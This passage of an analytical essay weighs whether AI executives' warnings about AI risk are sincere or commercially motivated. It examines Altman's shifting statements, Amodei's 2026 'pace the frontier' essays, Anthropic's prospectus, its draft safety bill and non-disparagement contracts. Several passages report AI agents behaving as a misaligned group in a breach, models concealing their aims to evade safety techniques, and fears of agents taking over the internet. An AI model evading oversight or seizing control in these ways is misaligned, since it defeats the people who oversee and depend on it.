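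Few said they had signed because they agreed with most of the letter. Ricardo Baeza-Yates, a computer scientist at Northeastern University, thought the request and the reasons for it were wrong, but knew the most prominent signatories would give it "a potential for public impact". An anonymous signatory hadn't read the whole letter. Alessandro Perilli, a former technology executive, saw the letter as the only way to get so much attention from the press and regulators. James Koppel, one of the few whose main worry was extinction, argued that even a 1% chance of it would be enough reason not to build more powerful systems. He saw the letter as an attempt to find common ground among as many people as possible.

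The signatories' own worries were mostly about misinformation, job losses, concentrated power and careless engineering. Andrew Barto, who later also signed the extinction statement, said that a civil engineer with a new kind of bridge wouldn't "just build a bridge and let the public try it". None of the signatories thought AI could be left entirely to the free market, and all were excited about some part of the field.

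These interviews are the best evidence that a public warning can be more alarming than the views of the people behind it. However, those people wanted attention and regulation, not to sell AI. People tend to describe their own motives favorably, though, and a signatory who wanted publicity for himself was unlikely to tell a student so. A commercial motive is easier to suspect in Musk's case, because he founded xAI in the same month that he signed a letter asking the leading developer to stop.

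### Altman since 2015

Altman has talked about AI risk for more than a decade, during which OpenAI went from an idea to one of the most valuable companies in the world. His latest position, quoted in The Indian Express article *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, is close to Amodei's.

| Date | Altman's words | OpenAI at the time |
|---|---|---|
| February 2015 | Superhuman machine intelligence is "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity" | Not yet founded |
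| 2023, before November | AI could "cause grievous harm to the world"; signs the extinction statement | Growing fast after the release of ChatGPT |
| November 2023 | "I actually don't think we're all going to go extinct" | A leading AI company with billions from Microsoft |
| September 2024 | An essay on the coming "Intelligence Age" specifies only one downside, disruption to jobs | Raising several billion dollars |
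| June 2025 | AI research shows a "larval version of recursive self-improvement" | Changing its legal structure to attract investors |
| September 2026 | "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier" | Recovering from the Hugging Face breach; delaying its share offering |

Expressing alarm about AI may have been useful to Altman even in 2015, when he had no AI product to promote. He needed founders and donors, and Musk, one of the first large donors, was already worried about AI. This weakens the common argument that Altman's 2015 remark must have been sincere because he had no product. He may still have meant it, since people often look for partners who share their fears.

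Between 2023 and 2025 his tone became calmer while the models became much more capable. He may have been reassured that the models mostly did what users asked. But investors also became far more important to OpenAI in that period, and if the second charge is right, that would have made his tone calmer too. His words alone don't show whether his tone changed because of his beliefs or his audience.

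The timing of events in 2026 is more helpful. OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach in July. In August it said it had temporarily slowed scaling, partly because early evidence suggested that its upcoming model, Astra, could reach the company's "critical" level of cybersecurity capability. On 6 September its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that developers would have to coordinate a slowdown if safety work could not keep up. Jacob Coxon resigned two days later. The public outcry may have affected what Altman said afterwards, but it can't explain the steps OpenAI had already announced, and new evidence explains those better.

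Altman also told a staff meeting around that time that OpenAI was willing to slow development alongside its rivals. Two people who attended told The New York Times, in an article carried by The Straits Times, that he hoped voluntary slowdowns would become normal until the industry had widely recognised safety standards. This is close to what he said in public, but it is only weak evidence against Coxon's charge that executives are more frightened in private, because a chief executive addressing the staff of a large company has to expect leaks, and Bloomberg had already reported the meeting.

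Altman also said that safety concerns would delay OpenAI's share offering. If that was the real reason, the delay is stronger evidence of concern than a social media post, because it means waiting for a large amount of money. But companies also delay offerings for financial reasons, and outsiders can't check which reason mattered here.

### Amodei's change of mind

Amodei did not sign the pause letter of March 2023. In his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (12 September 2026), he explained that a pause "made little sense" in 2023 because nobody had a good answer for what to do with the extra time. He said models were too weak to deceive people or carry out cyberattacks, so studying their alignment was like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria.

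By January 2026 he was criticising both extremes. In an essay quoted by SiliconANGLE (2026), he compared the "doomerism" of 2023 and 2024 to religion and science fiction, but wrote that the world was "considerably closer to real danger in 2026". In September he argued that developers must slow down improvements to their models. He said that AI had been speeding up its own development since about the summer, and that the Hugging Face breach had shown what a misaligned group of agents would try to do. He feared that a more capable group could take over the entire internet within six to twelve months.

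Amodei's estimate of the danger seems to have changed much less than his advice. In *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, Nolan (2026) reports his probability of AI destroying humanity as 10% to 25%. Amodei gave the same range in 2023 for something going catastrophically wrong, and in 2025 he put the chance of things going "really, really badly" at 25%. He says his advice changed because a delay would be more useful now that current models give researchers something worth studying, which is consistent with a constant probability. Readers can check part of the argument because independent investigators have written up the breach, but the claim that AI is speeding up AI research relies heavily on evidence from the companies themselves.

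Commercial interest explains Amodei's 2026 position more easily than his 2023 one. The pause letter would have stopped work on anything more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 while letting weaker rivals catch up to it. Anthropic was one of those rivals, so it might have supported the letter if it had cared only about competition, although a pause would also have delayed the larger models it was raising money to build. By September 2026 Anthropic was at or near the front, and a coordinated slowdown could help keep it there. The newsletter writer Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, describes a range of reactions to the essay, including the view that it was a marketing ploy before Anthropic's share offering. China's Global Times accused Amodei of seeking "regulatory monopolies" to hold China back.

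If the essay was a marketing ploy, it was a risky one. Martin, a former US Treasury official, notes in *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint* that AI stocks fell the following week. Martin thinks the market gives even executives who sincerely want to slow down a strong incentive not to.

Other critics thought the essay asked for too little. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI and DeepMind, told Reuters that the companies' version of pacing the frontier is "don't speed up a lot", according to The Jerusalem Post. He thinks they exaggerate how far slowing down is purely a coordination problem. Anthropic and OpenAI both launched new models in the month their leaders called for restraint. Anthropic took only one of Amodei's three steps on its own, which was to give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees. Its use of computing power is also hard to reconcile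 with extreme fear. Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk* reports that safety work used about 6% of the computing power Anthropic devoted to AI research in a sample week in July. But computing power is a poor measure of safety work, since some safety work needs many people and few chips.

In November, Amodei called a pause "infeasible and undesirable" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), but proposed a legal speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement. He also objected to treating AI as a roll of "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster, arguing that the risk depends on what developers and governments do. This belief lets a person warn of catastrophe and keep building AI without contradiction. It is also convenient for the head of an AI company, and his confidence that the right choices can make the risks "very small" goes beyond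 anything researchers have shown.

### What Anthropic told investors

In its S-1, which became public on 26 October, Anthropic warned that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and acknowledged that this concern exists "within our organization". An S-1 is the prospectus a company files with the Securities and Exchange Commission when it first sells shares to the American public.

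Such a warning may reflect legal caution, because lawyers have good reasons to list every risk they can think of. If a prospectus leaves out something important and the shares fall, investors can sue the company, its directors and the banks that sold the shares. The company can be liable even if the omission was an honest mistake, and the law that shields many corporate forecasts doesn't cover a first share offering. An unnecessary warning does the company almost no harm. Jay Ritter, who studies share offerings at the University of Florida, told CBS News that companies commonly disclose a sprawling set of risks (*Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*).

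Anthropic's filing spent 93 of its 335 pages, or 28%, on risks. A few months earlier, SpaceX, which owns xAI, had spent about 14% of its prospectus on them. The page count is a poor measure of how worried Anthropic is about AI, because many of the pages cover cyberattacks on the company, lawsuits and the loss of key staff.

The specific admissions in Anthropic's filing are more informative than the word "existential", because a lawyer could not have copied them from another company's filing. Anthropic wrote that its models perform a growing share of its research, including safety research, and that misaligned behaviour could undermine this work. It added that models have become better at getting around some safety techniques by concealing their aims, and that its ability to measure alignment "may decline as a result". These statements agree with what its researchers had said in public, and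 the company made them in a document where a false statement could lead to a lawsuit. The State of AI had pointed out in September that talking about existential risk had few consequences for Anthropic until its officers had to sign a legal document about it.

Mowshowitz reads the same filing as evidence of pressure in the other direction. He objects that Anthropic mentions existential risk only briefly, treats alignment mostly as an ordinary engineering problem and tries to sound as much as possible like a normal company. He also found that the core business plan is recursive self-improvement, the process that worried Amodei in September. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, complains that Anthropic says little about risks to people other than investors. This is partly because the filing is meant to tell buyers what could reduce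 the value of their shares. Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic's shares and bonds would perform identically if AI killed everyone, so extinction hardly matters to that calculation.

Other messages to investors were more optimistic. In the video for the roadshow, the company's presentation to potential investors, Amodei said that "we can create an age of miracles" but added that Anthropic had to manage the risks carefully, according to Inquisitr's *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, above planned range* (2026). The founders combined promise and risk in their letter to shareholders, which said that "anything so powerful can be used for ill as well as good", as quoted in Mint's *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. An investor could read that as a warning or as praise for the product, and the founders may well have meant both.

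On 19 November, the first day of trading, Amodei spoke more plainly. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO* reported that he listed loss of control among his concerns and said that "the most difficult safety work lies ahead of us". By then investors had agreed to pay $83 a share, more than the $70 to $78 Anthropic had planned. The shares opened at $111.50, and the offering raised a record $81.3 billion.

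The record sale shows that a company can warn of extinction and still attract investors, which weakens the idea that a frontier company has to hide its concerns to raise money. It doesn't show whether the warnings helped, because nobody knows what the shares would have sold for without them. Amodei and his company changed the emphasis a good deal between these audiences, putting benefits first for investors and danger first in the September essay, but they named serious risks to all of them.

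### What Anthropic asked of Congress

On 16 October Politico reported that Anthropic had been quietly showing members of Congress a draft bill on AI safety. Under the draft, the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls. The Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal judge to block the model, and no other agency could intervene, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. Developers would have to test their models, disclose the findings and have registered outside evaluators examine them. The evaluators would have 72 hours to report an imminent danger.

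Mother Jones' *Anthropic's AI safety bill has an alarming threshold for government action* (2026) objected that the government could do nothing about a model likely to kill only a few people, or about fraud. California's SB 53, a 2025 law that Anthropic had endorsed, already used the same thresholds, 50 people and $1 billion, to define catastrophic risk, though it requires companies to plan and report and doesn't let the state block a model. The word "imminent" is a bigger problem. Amodei had warned a month earlier that AI agents might be able to take over the internet in six to twelve months, and a judge might well decide that a danger that far off isn't imminent.

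Safety advocates disagreed about how bad Anthropic's leaked draft bill was. Mowshowitz quotes two of them in *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*. Ketan Ramakrishnan called it "astonishingly bad". Charlie Bullock, of the Institute for Law & AI, thought it was "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a bill already before the House of Representatives. His main reason was that the draft gave officials much less power to write rules and shut models down in an emergency, though he thought it was better on evaluators' access to information. Mowshowitz concluded that Anthropic worried more about rules being enforced against it than about whether the government could enforce rules on everyone.

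Anthropic had a specific reason to fear officials. The Trump administration had banned it from Pentagon work in February and in June forced it to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks. Bullock acknowledged that an emergency power is among the easiest powers for a hostile president to abuse. Requiring officials to convince a judge would protect Anthropic's business and could also protect any developer from political revenge.

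The draft bill's plan to override some state laws is harder to defend. In June Anthropic had written that states should keep full authority over AI unless Congress passed a strong federal law, and critics did not think this draft was one. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* quotes a response from Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team. Cimino wrote that the draft translated earlier proposals for a few congressional offices and did not include everything the company wanted. He said Amodei's ideas on pacing were too new to be in it, and he promised to revise the wording on state laws.

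The draft is poor evidence for the usual capture charge, that a company spreads fear to win heavy rules that burden its rivals, because it would have kept government power over Anthropic limited as well. Anthropic publicly describes a grave danger but asked lawmakers for less than that danger seems to require, which fits ordinary lobbying better. Lobbyists often ask for what they think can pass, so the bill isn't a measure of how large Anthropic's leaders believe the risk is. Amodei's November proposals went further, with audits, embedded evaluators and the speed limit. Either those ideas took two months to work out, as Cimino's reply suggests, or the criticism had an effect.

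### Contracts that discouraged criticism

The clearest documentary evidence of pressure to stay silent comes from employment contracts. In May 2024 Vox reported that OpenAI had been asking departing employees to promise never to criticise the company and to keep that promise secret. Those who refused risked losing their vested equity, the stake in the company they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked on AI governance there, refused to sign and expected to give up about 85% of his family's wealth. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said he was embarrassed, had not known about the provision, and that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity. OpenAI then released most former employees from the promise. That July, Anthropic admitted that some of its severance agreements had contained similar terms and said it would not enforce them.

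These terms banned criticism of the company but not praise, so they pushed public statements only downward. The silence of people who left OpenAI before mid-2024 is therefore weak evidence that they were unworried. However, a former employee could have warned about AI in general without breaking the terms. The terms also don't explain why executives, who wrote them, might sound calm.

In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and DeepMind, six of them anonymous, published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They asked companies to stop enforcing agreements that prevent criticism about risk, to set up an anonymous way to reach boards, regulators and independent experts, to support open criticism, and not to punish people who go public after other channels fail. They argued that ordinary whistleblower laws weren't enough, because those laws mostly protect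 people who report illegal acts, and many of the risks they feared were not yet regulated.

Some of that gap has since closed. Since January 2026, SB 53 has protected certain employees of frontier developers in California who report a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, even if the company has broken no law. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. In the European Union, whistleblower rules have covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026. In 2025, Senator Chuck Grassley introduced a federal bill to protect AI whistleblowers, but Congress had not passed any AI law by October 2026. Anthropic's listing also protects its staff, because US law bars public companies from punishing employees who report suspected fraud against shareholders.

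The California protection is narrower than the signatories requested. It applies only to employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious safety incidents. It covers reports to colleagues with authority, the state attorney general or federal officials, but not to the press. Coxon worked on training models and posted his warning publicly, so this law would probably not have protected him even if he had kept his job.
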